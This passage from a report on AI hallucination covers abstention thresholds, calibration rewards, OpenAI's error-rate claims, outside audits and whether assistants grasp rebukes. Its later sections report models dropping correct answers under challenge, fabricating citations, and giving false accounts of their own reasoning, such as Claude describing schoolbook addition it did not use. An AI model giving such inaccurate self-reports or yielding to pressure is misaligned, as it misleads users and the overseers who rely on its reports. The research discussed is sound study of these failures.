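This is positive only when p is greater than t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold, and abstain otherwise. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points (OpenAI's preprint says 2, which is a misprint), and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. The table gives the average score for answering:

| Threshold | Cost of an error | 60% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
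|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

An assistant that is 80% likely to be right about the weekly allowance should state it when the threshold is 0.75 but not when it is 0.9.

Penalizing errors can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than the company's newer model but made nearly three times as many errors. With a 3-point penalty for each error, o4-mini averages −2.01 per question and the newer model −0.56. Both would have scored higher, at zero, by abstaining on every question.

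Exams have long penalized wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. OpenAI's proposal differs by printing the rule in the question and by changing the benchmarks developers already compete on, instead of adding a separate test for hallucinations. Printing the rule matters because the right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can carry. A model that knows the rule can guess in the first case and abstain in the second. When they stated the rule, the newer OpenAI model also became the more accurate of the two, which suggests that it had been abstaining on some questions it would have guessed correctly.

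### Do models follow the rule?

A model that is told the threshold may not apply it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that the four models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but that all four still scored below a program that always abstains at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

Moon then tested twelve versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, the threshold made almost no difference, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

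Moon tested whether the models ignored the threshold because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right. The test gave them the estimate, with statements such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. Although the models only had to compare two numbers, they averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Larger models may do better, but a developer who sees abstentions rise after a change of instructions should still check whether they rise on the questions the model is likely to get wrong.

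### Training a model to follow it

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt to train one model for many thresholds failed. The training method has the model write several replies to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

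Suppose half the replies to a question are wrong and half abstain. At a threshold of 0.5 their rewards are −1 and 0, and at 0.9 they are −9 and 0. After the subtraction and division, both pairs become −1 and +1. The larger penalty has disappeared, so the model has almost no way to learn that the threshold matters.

He and colleagues left out the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds during training, because a few huge penalties would otherwise have dominated it. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on mathematics and on questions that require combining facts from several passages. As the requested threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with the older methods hardly changed.

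That is real control, though 81% is still short of the 90% requested. The model did worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, its accuracy on the questions it answered averaged 38 percentage points below the requested level, and a model that was always wrong would have averaged 45 points below. A model with 30 billion weights did little better, at 37 points below. Abstaining would help most on these questions, which resemble the ones people ask about local rates and little-known individuals.

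### Rewards for stated confidence

A developer can also have the model answer every question and say how sure it is. Damani and colleagues reward the answer and the stated confidence together:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. A stated confidence of 95% gives a reward of 0.9975 if the answer is right and −0.9025 if it is wrong, or about 0.24 on average. A stated confidence of 60% gives 0.84 or −0.36, which averages 0.36.

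The general formula shows why this works. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then p², so the model also gets a higher reward for answers that are more likely to be right. Without the correctness term, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

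Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which come with passages of text. They removed some of the relevant passages to make some questions much harder than others. To measure the expected calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. An error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

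| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the kind of question it had trained on, the model became almost perfectly calibrated and lost less than a point of accuracy. On the other tests, its calibration error was less than half that of the model rewarded only for right answers, but at 21 points it was still large. Training on mathematics gave a similar result. Calibration error was 0.10 on mathematics, compared with 0.26 under the ordinary reward, and 0.25 on other tests, compared with 0.49.

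Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues added only this request to the model trained on right answers, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. But even the model trained with the new reward sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true, especially on unfamiliar tests.

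*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained with this reward and several similar ones still state high confidence most of the time. It also reports that the original method has lower calibration error than the paper's own method only within the training domain. This may be partly because training can only reward confidence levels that the model already produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If the model almost never says "20%", it gets little chance to learn when "20%" would be right. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to improve the estimate by also using the confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

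### How current models trade accuracy for caution

Some benchmarks now penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention scores zero, so answering improves the expected score only above a confidence threshold of 0.5. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

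At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but with a net score of 46 it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered the rest.

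The choice between these two depends on the cost of an error. The table recalculates their scores for other penalties:

| Cost of an error | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

These are estimates from rounded figures, and either model might abstain more if told the penalty was higher. But they show how much a scoreboard's penalty matters, because with no penalty, the model that makes over four times as many errors scores higher.

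Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Claude Fable 5.1's rate is about 69%, even though only 22% of its replies were wrong. A low rate doesn't make a model useful. In early September the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest in November, at 4%, but it wasn't among the top three on net score, which means it got at most about 48% of the questions right.

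### Objections

The ratings in the previous section suggest that users may prefer an assistant that sounds sure. If an assistant loses customers by admitting ignorance, its developer has a reason to stop it from doing so. Letting users or operators set how confident the assistant must be before it answers would help, because someone who wants a best guess could ask for one, but it wouldn't remove the commercial pressure. The experiments here scored answers against a key, so they can't show whether people would keep using an assistant that declined half their questions.

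A more cautious assistant also withholds more right answers. If we treat the averages from He and colleagues as one pool of 100 questions, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 prevented about 16 wrong answers and withheld about 14 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if the user only wanted a suggestion. An assistant can often avoid this choice by hedging, which the reward for stated confidence encourages. Simply counting answers as right, wrong or abstained gives no credit for hedging, a shortcoming that OpenAI acknowledges in its own proposal.

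A model's wording also may not reflect its internal probabilities. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions found that its probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after later training. In Moon's small models, the stage that trains on preferences between answers was associated with a 9-point rise in overconfidence on such questions. Training the stated confidence directly avoids this problem, but the results so far are coarse. A study by He and colleagues found that a model trained with the reward from Damani and colleagues gave its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points. A product must also turn the number into natural language, because users are unlikely to want an assistant to say it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

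An abstention rate can't show whether the assistant's internal estimates are accurate. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) therefore recommends publishing the rate alongside a score for stated confidence, with results for easy and hard questions shown separately.

The most serious doubt is whether calibration learned on test questions carries over to real use. Calibration weakened in every comparison here when the questions changed. Moon also tried leaving the decision to a separate program, which compared the model's estimate of its own accuracy with the threshold. After Moon adjusted the program on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than offering the model the words "I abstain". Training on more varied questions may help, and so would tests of finished products. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores products that look up documents before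 they answer, with a penalty of 4 points for each error. It doesn't tell them about the penalty, so it measures the caution that customers get.

Changing facts would remain a problem even with varied questions, because the reward depends on an answer key. If the key dates from before April, training rewards the model for saying it is 95% sure the allowance is £80. The model may be well calibrated on the questions in the key and still be confidently wrong about the new rate.

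## Have error rates in deployed assistants fallen, and did feedback cause it?

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which tests new models on conversations that users flagged for factual errors. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI said the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on especially difficult flagged conversations, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance.

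### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, describes a test of factual accuracy on three sets of prompts. The first set represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, the second consists of conversations that users of earlier models flagged for factual errors, and the third consists of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access looks for false claims in each answer. OpenAI reports the share of claims that are false and the share of answers that contain at least one false claim.

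In August OpenAI ran the same kinds of test on the two models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-5.6 Sol went to the Plus and Pro plans, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna to the Free and Go plans. The August figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026):

| New model | Compared with | Fact-heavy conversations | Flagged conversations | High-stakes prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer errors | 37.3% fewer | 52.5% fewer |
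| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 30% fewer | About 30% fewer | Over 60% fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 60% fewer | About 60% fewer | About 60% fewer |

If the reductions multiply, GPT-5.6 Sol makes about a quarter as many errors on flagged conversations as GPT-5.3 Instant did (0.627 × 0.4 ≈ 0.25). This assumes that both comparisons used the same prompts and grader, but OpenAI warns, when discussing its other safety scores, that its datasets and graders change between documents.

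van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, gives a reduction of about 68% for Sol, also from OpenAI. This is the fall in answers with at least one error, although the article's opening line turns it into 68% fewer errors. An answer with five false claims counts once on that measure, just like an answer with one, so the two measures can fall by different amounts.

Errors have also risen between versions. GPT-6 Luna had been available to free users for three weeks when OpenAI updated it on 29 October 2026 to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than August's GPT-5.6 Luna.

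Shorter answers could raise the share of claims that are false if the model mostly cuts true background detail, but they should also make an answer less likely to contain any false claim. If the six measures are the two error rates on each of the three sets, both rates rose, so shorter answers can't fully explain the increase. Warmer models made more errors in the Oxford experiment, but making this model less flattering evidently didn't make it more accurate.

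These results are hard to judge because OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations each set contains, which earlier models produced the flagged ones, how often the grader is wrong, or whether the tested models could search the web. It also doesn't say whether it trained on any of the flagged conversations or used them to choose between candidate models before the final test. The percentages are relative, so "37.3% fewer" could describe a fall from 40% to 25% or from 4% to 2.5%. OpenAI puts the underlying rates in a chart and says they don't reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use.

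OpenAI doesn't say whether its grader counts a false claim that the model later takes back, and an example in its announcement shows why that matters. A user asks whether some algebra looks okay. Both models answer that it is correct, then find that the user's solution fails when they put it back into the equation. GPT-5.3 Instant wrongly concludes that there is no solution, while GPT-5.5 Instant finds the faulty step and solves the equation. GPT-5.5 Instant's answer is better, but someone who stopped reading either answer at "Yes - this is correct" would still believe the algebra was right.

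### Why collected failures improve on their own

Prompts that an assistant has failed tend to produce fewer failures when retested, even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant fails 60% of the time on half of all prompts and 10% of the time on the other half. A developer tries 500 prompts of each kind and keeps the 350 that fail. When the developer retests those 350 on the same model, only 185 of them, or about 53%, fail again, so failures seem to have fallen by 47%.

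This happens because some prompts failed the first time through bad luck. Statisticians call it regression to the mean. If p is a prompt's chance of failing, then

share of collected failures that fail again = average of p² / average of p

In the example this is 0.185/0.35, or about 0.53. It equals 1 only if every prompt either always fails or never does.

To avoid mistaking luck for progress, a developer has to rerun the old model on the collected prompts and use that result as the baseline. Suppose a new model is a quarter less likely than the old one to fail on every prompt. It would fail on about 139 of the 350 collected prompts, or 40%. That looks like a 60% improvement on the original 350 failures, but comparing it with the old model's rerun gives the correct figure of 25%.

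Rerunning the old model still leaves another bias. Most of the collected prompts are ones on which the old model is weak, and the new model may be weak on others. The next table compares two models that are equally unreliable overall but have opposite weaknesses:

| Prompts | Old model's failure rate | New model's failure rate | Prompts collected | Old model fails again | New model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
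| 500 on topic A | 60% | 10% | 300 | 180 | 30 |
| 500 on topic B | 10% | 60% | 50 | 5 | 30 |
| All 1,000 | 35% | 35% | 350 | 185 | 60 |

On the failures collected from the old model, the new model makes 68% fewer errors, but a user who asks about both topics equally often sees no overall improvement. If the failures had been collected from the new model instead, the old model would appear more accurate.

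The baseline seems fair, since OpenAI compares two models' answers to the same prompts. The 37.3% could still be inflated if each model does well where the other fails. That probably had little effect on the August results, because both GPT-5.6 models improved about as much on the fact-heavy conversations, which OpenAI didn't select for past failures, as on the flagged ones.

Regression to the mean can also mislead users. Someone who gets a wrong answer on Sunday, complains, and asks again on Monday may get the right answer even if the complaint had no effect.

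### What outside audits found

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, examines this kind of variation. The charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the answers on factual accuracy, use of sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, the chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the test began in mid-July.

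Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the most sensitive subjects. But when Full Fact asked how much money asylum seekers receive to live on, a question much like the one about the weekly allowance, several chatbots cited a weekly rate of £8.86, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Gemini and Claude gave the old figure as the current one in some of their answers, more than a year after the change.

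On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several models gave the correct year for England's last major football trophy on some days (2025, when the women's team won the European Championship) but gave 2022 on others. Some also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

Gemini made one of its errors when Full Fact asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and answered 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes arrivals on 1 August. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet.

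This first round can't show whether error rates are falling, but Full Fact plans further reports over the next year. Repeating the same questions would allow a fair comparison, as long as Full Fact updates its answer key when the facts change. However, it has published the questions and its answers, so a developer could correct its assistant's responses to those 22 questions without improving any others. Full Fact could check for this by adding a few unpublished questions to each round.

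NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) does compare two years, and its results look much worse than OpenAI's. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tests whether ten leading AI tools repeat false claims about topics in the news. They did so 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero.

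Much of the increase therefore came from the tools answering more questions. About 26% of their answers were false in 2024 (18 out of 69), and 35% were in 2025. If all their other answers were sound, the share of questions with a sound answer also rose, from 51% to 65%. If a sound answer earns one point and a false one loses one, the tools' score per 100 questions hardly changed, from 33 to 30. If a false answer loses three points instead, the score fell from −3 to −40. Whether the tools got worse depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer.

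The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, have studied assistants' answers to news questions, but their studies are harder to compare. In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists checked four assistants' answers to 100 questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that they found errors in 51% of the answers. A larger study in October 2025 found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, 37% of Copilot's, 36% of ChatGPT's and 30% of Perplexity's, an average of about 45%. The fall from 51% may reflect different questions and graders rather than better assistants.

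These percentages also include problems other than false statements. In the October study, 72% of Gemini's answers had a problem with attribution, such as having no source, compared with 24% of ChatGPT's. Some answers were wrong, as when Perplexity said that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law doesn't regulate it. An assistant could halve its overall problem rate by citing sources properly and still make as many false statements as before.

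Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. In May 2026 it reported at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the data.

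*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published by the American broadcaster NPR in August 2026, reported a more favourable result. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots correctly debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They left a false story unchallenged less often than ordinary search results, which were counted as failing when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories.

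NewsGuard's 35% failure rate in 2025 and NPR's rate of about 25% in 2026 don't establish that failures fell, because NPR used only state propaganda and the two tests may have covered different products. With 30 questions, the margin of error for a single chatbot is also about 15 percentage points either way. Google disagreed with the method because it considered such questions rare and thought many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

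Models also change faster than auditors can test them. GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default for three months, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that GPT-6.2 was already replacing that model's successor on 24 November. An audit that takes ten weeks may describe a model that few people still use. Most of these tests also appear to score an assistant's answer to a single question, so they would miss the kind of loss that UNESCO and University College London measured when a user disputed a right answer.

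### Fewer errors per answer, but more answers

Total errors can rise even when the error rate falls. If an assistant makes 37.3% fewer errors per answer but people ask it twice as many questions, it makes about 25% more errors in total (0.627 × 2 ≈ 1.25). Use has to grow by only about 59% to cancel out that reduction, and by 150% to cancel out a 60% reduction. These calculations are only illustrative, because OpenAI measured its reductions on selected prompts rather than on everything people ask.

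Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews. At that scale, even rare errors reach many people. If one user in a thousand saw a false summary each month (an invented rate), 2.5 million people would see one.

Someone deciding whether to trust the next answer needs the error rate, while a health service dealing with the consequences of bad advice needs the total number of errors. Ideally, that total would be broken down by kind of error, because a thousand wrong football results do less harm than ten wrong drug doses.

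A growing total doesn't show that people are worse informed, either, because they might otherwise have used a search engine, asked a friend or not looked at all. On NPR's questions, people would have seen fewer unchallenged falsehoods from a chatbot than from search links, but more from the summary above the links.

### What could have caused the improvement?

On OpenAI's own tests, error rates fell substantially between May and August 2026. The outside audits neither confirm nor refute a fall, because none repeated a test over those months. Feedback could have contributed to OpenAI's results, but OpenAI didn't credit it in the announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant and mentioned the flagged conversations only as a test. Those conversations might still have helped if OpenAI used them to choose which version to release.

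If OpenAI had also trained its models on the flagged errors, those errors should have fallen more than others. But the high-stakes prompts improved more than the flagged conversations in May, and the fact-heavy conversations improved about as much as the flagged ones in August. This is weak evidence against a large effect specific to flagged errors, since flagged conversations may be harder to fix. It also can't rule out that training on complaints made the models more careful about everything, which would improve all three sets together.

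The evidence that complaints change individual answers is clearer. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Google said it had updated some responses, and DuckDuckGo says it "continuously" fixes answers that users flag. Some answers also improved after Full Fact published its fact-checks, though other causes may have contributed. Such corrections can matter a great deal to the people who ask those questions, but a handful would barely change an error rate measured over millions of answers.

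Better models are a likely cause of the fall. On both the flagged and the fact-heavy conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's errors fell by about twice as much as those of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released on the same day. Sol's greater ability could explain the difference, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the two had the same training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* also attributes those models' strengths, including factuality, to methods similar to those behind GPT-6 Astra, its largest model. But in the Open Data Institute's test on public services, smaller models often gave results comparable to those of large ones, according to Computer Weekly.

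Web search changed at the same time. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant is better at deciding when to search, which should help most with recent facts such as a new benefit rate. But NewsGuard blames search for the rise in false answers between 2024 and 2025, because the tools began to draw on unreliable pages instead of declining to answer. The benefit of search may also depend on the language. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* audited six chatbots on news from six BBC regional services. Only one of those services publishes in English, but nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English. The audit links the chatbots' weaker performance in Hindi to this reliance on English sources.

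The error rates could also have fallen because the models declined to answer more often, or because they made vaguer claims, in which the grader would find fewer errors. OpenAI's figures for false claims and false answers don't show how often the models declined.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A developer could measure the effect of feedback by withholding some of it at random. It would collect, say, 2,000 user-flagged errors, check that they were errors, and use a random half of the corrections in training. It would then test the new model on both halves, with the questions reworded so that the model couldn't succeed by memorizing an answer.

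Suppose the old model, when rerun, fails on 53% of each half. The new model fails on 40% of the withheld half and 30% of the half it trained on. The 10-point difference between the halves is the effect of training on those particular corrections. The fall from 53% to 40% on the withheld half has other causes, such as a better model or better search.

Training on one correction may also reduce related errors in the withheld half. A user's complaint about one benefit rate could teach the model to look up all of them. The 10 points would then understate the effect of feedback. To measure the wider effect, the developer could train a second copy of the model on the same amount of other material and none of the complaints. Testing both copies with search on and off would show how much search contributes. Each test would need to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so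 that a more cautious model didn't look like a more knowledgeable one.

The developer would also need a random sample of ordinary conversations, because flagged ones leave out every error that users believed. OpenAI already does something similar for disallowed content. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took a broadly representative set of recent conversations, had the new model write a new last reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. If OpenAI checked the old and new replies for factual errors in the same way, it could estimate whether the new model also makes fewer of the errors nobody reports.

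## Can an assistant understand a rebuke, and does it matter?

People often correct an assistant by telling it off, as they would a person. Suppose a human adviser says that the weekly allowance is £80, and a client plans a budget around that figure. The client later says, "It went up to £84 in April. You should have checked." The client is telling the adviser the new rate, demanding that advisers check a rate before they quote it, seeking an acknowledgement such as an apology, and discouraging the adviser from repeating the mistake. The same words typed to an assistant may not do all of this.

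### Why philosophers tie blame to understanding

The modern debate about blame owes much to P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). In it, he called resentment, gratitude and similar feelings "reactive attitudes". Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, describes them as responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show each other. If someone treads on a passenger's toe on a crowded bus, the passenger may well be angry, but the anger usually fades if the passenger learns that somebody pushed the other person.

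Resentment is also out of place when the other person is hardly a responsible agent. Holton, in *Free Will XI*, gives children and mentally ill people as examples. Strawson thought we take an "objective attitude" towards such people and try to manage, treat or train them. The Open University explains in its course material that this attitude makes some dealings with them impossible. In Strawson's example, we can fight someone we regard this way, but we can't quarrel with them.

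Gary Watson developed the idea that blame is a form of moral address in "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987). To blame someone is to make a demand of them, which makes sense only if they can understand it. Michael McKenna's *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012) compares the exchange to a conversation. According to the publisher's summary on the book's University of Arizona page, an action carries a meaning that depends on the will behind it, much as a remark carries the speaker's meaning. For example, an adviser who couldn't be bothered to check shows a lack of regard for the client. The client can respond, "You should have checked," and the adviser can then explain, apologize or dispute the charge.

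On these accounts, a demand requires someone who can understand it, and an apology has value only if the person apologizing accepts that they did wrong. Discouragement is a partial exception, because a scolding may stop a dog from stealing food even if the dog doesn't understand that stealing is wrong. But that is training, and Watson and McKenna were writing about more than training.

Some philosophers doubt that blame has to be a form of communication, since people blame others in private and even blame the dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts in which blame is closer to grading and requires no emotion. A user could give an assistant's answer a low grade without assuming that the assistant understood the criticism. But these accounts also hold that the person who gets the low grade is responsible for the act, and nobody has shown that an assistant is responsible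 for its answers.

### Which parts of a rebuke reach the assistant?

The information in a rebuke becomes part of the assistant's context, so the correct figure can fix an error regardless of what the assistant understands about blame.

A user who tells an assistant it is wrong wants a correct answer, but the rebuke may only produce a different one. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. At three stages of training, the model abandoned between 22% and 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the model treated the feedback as an instruction to change its answer rather than as evidence. The low correction rate may also reflect how hard the questions were, since the model initially got most of them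 wrong.

Some of this apparent obedience may occur because models lack room to reason. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested small models with a bare challenge to their answers. When replies were too short for a model to finish its reasoning, a single tendency to change answers accounted for both bad reversals and good corrections. With longer replies, the two varied separately, and in most settings the corrections became the larger effect. The researchers also told one model in its system prompt not to change an answer without a reason. With short replies, the rate at which it gave up right answers went from 7.9% to 7.3%, which they count as no measurable effect.

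Discouraging repetition is harder still. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that sent commands to other software. When a command failed, leaving it and its error message in the context made all six models more likely to write the same command again. When each model wrote its most probable next command, it copied the failed one exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the command in the text rather than from the error message. In a separate test on repairing code, error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, so the models could read the messages to some extent.

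An adviser may check the next rate because they remember the last complaint, but an assistant normally starts a new conversation with no memory of it. The closest thing to a lasting deterrent is for the developer to train the model on the complaint. Training calculates changes to the model's weights, so it could work even if the model understood nothing about the rebuke.

### What an apology is worth

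A good human apology admits the mistake, often explains it, and implies that the person will try not to repeat it. An assistant can write all of this without changing anything. In their experiments on user feedback, Don-Yehiya and colleagues warned their human graders about the "superficial fix", in which a reply acknowledges the complaint but leaves the content as it was. "Sorry, I'll be more careful in future" has a similar fault if nothing carries the promise into the next conversation.

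An assistant may also apologize for something it didn't do. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted the word "bread" as Claude's reply to a question about a crooked painting. When they asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude typically apologized and called it an accident.

They then repeated the test after adding the internal activity pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier processing. This time Claude accepted the word as its own and said it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after a line about a crooked painting. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, not just on how odd the word looked in the transcript. But the researchers had planted the word both times, so neither the apology nor the story gave the real cause.

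### Explanations that may not report the cause

Naked Capitalism's *Richard Murphy Gets ChatGPT to Describe How It Inherently Makes Shit Up* (2025) records what happened when Murphy asked ChatGPT why it had cited articles from his own blog that didn't exist. ChatGPT replied that he was right to challenge the citations, and that it had generated plausible-sounding titles and dates to suit the theme. This is a fair description of how hallucinations arise, but ChatGPT could have produced it from the many published accounts of hallucination, without access to what had happened in this case.

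Anthropic found that a model described a different method from the one it had used. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, in which 6 plus 9 makes 15 and the 1 carries over.

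Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason. Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but it had to develop its own way of doing it. In another test, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, and the researchers found no sign of that calculation. Their method captures only a fraction of what happens in the model, so this is weaker evidence than the addition example, where they could see what Claude did instead.

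People also misreport their reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in which participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices. It reports a similar result for language models. When the right option was always listed first in a set of examples, models picked up the pattern and chose the first option, but usually gave other reasons for their choice.

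Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from a made-up account. Anthropic's researchers therefore tested whether Claude could detect a concept they had planted. They recorded the internal activity that goes with text in capital letters, added it to Claude's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether Claude noticed an injected thought. In one successful trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting. It passed this kind of test about 20% of the time at best, and more often it noticed nothing or became confused.

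Researchers disagree even about what the successes show. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspected that the models detect only that something is unusual. They couldn't experiment on Claude's internals, so they used four models whose weights are public. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept, with no change to its internal activity. The models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when they were instructed to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt.

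*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable. It identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where the model locates it. But it offers only indirect evidence for the claim Singh and colleagues dispute, that the reports come from a representation of the model's own state.

A self-report can also be right for the wrong reason. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore requires a report to be accurate and to be caused by the process it describes. Training on accuracy alone may not meet the second requirement. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), models trained to report on themselves scored well but failed tests that intervened on the model. Adding such interventions to training improved their reports.

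None of these experiments asked a model why it had given someone a wrong benefit rate. If an assistant says "I relied on last year's rates page", an operator could waste time looking for a page the product never fetched. The product's record of its searches would be better evidence, though the explanation may still suggest where to look first.

### Does harsh wording make answers better?

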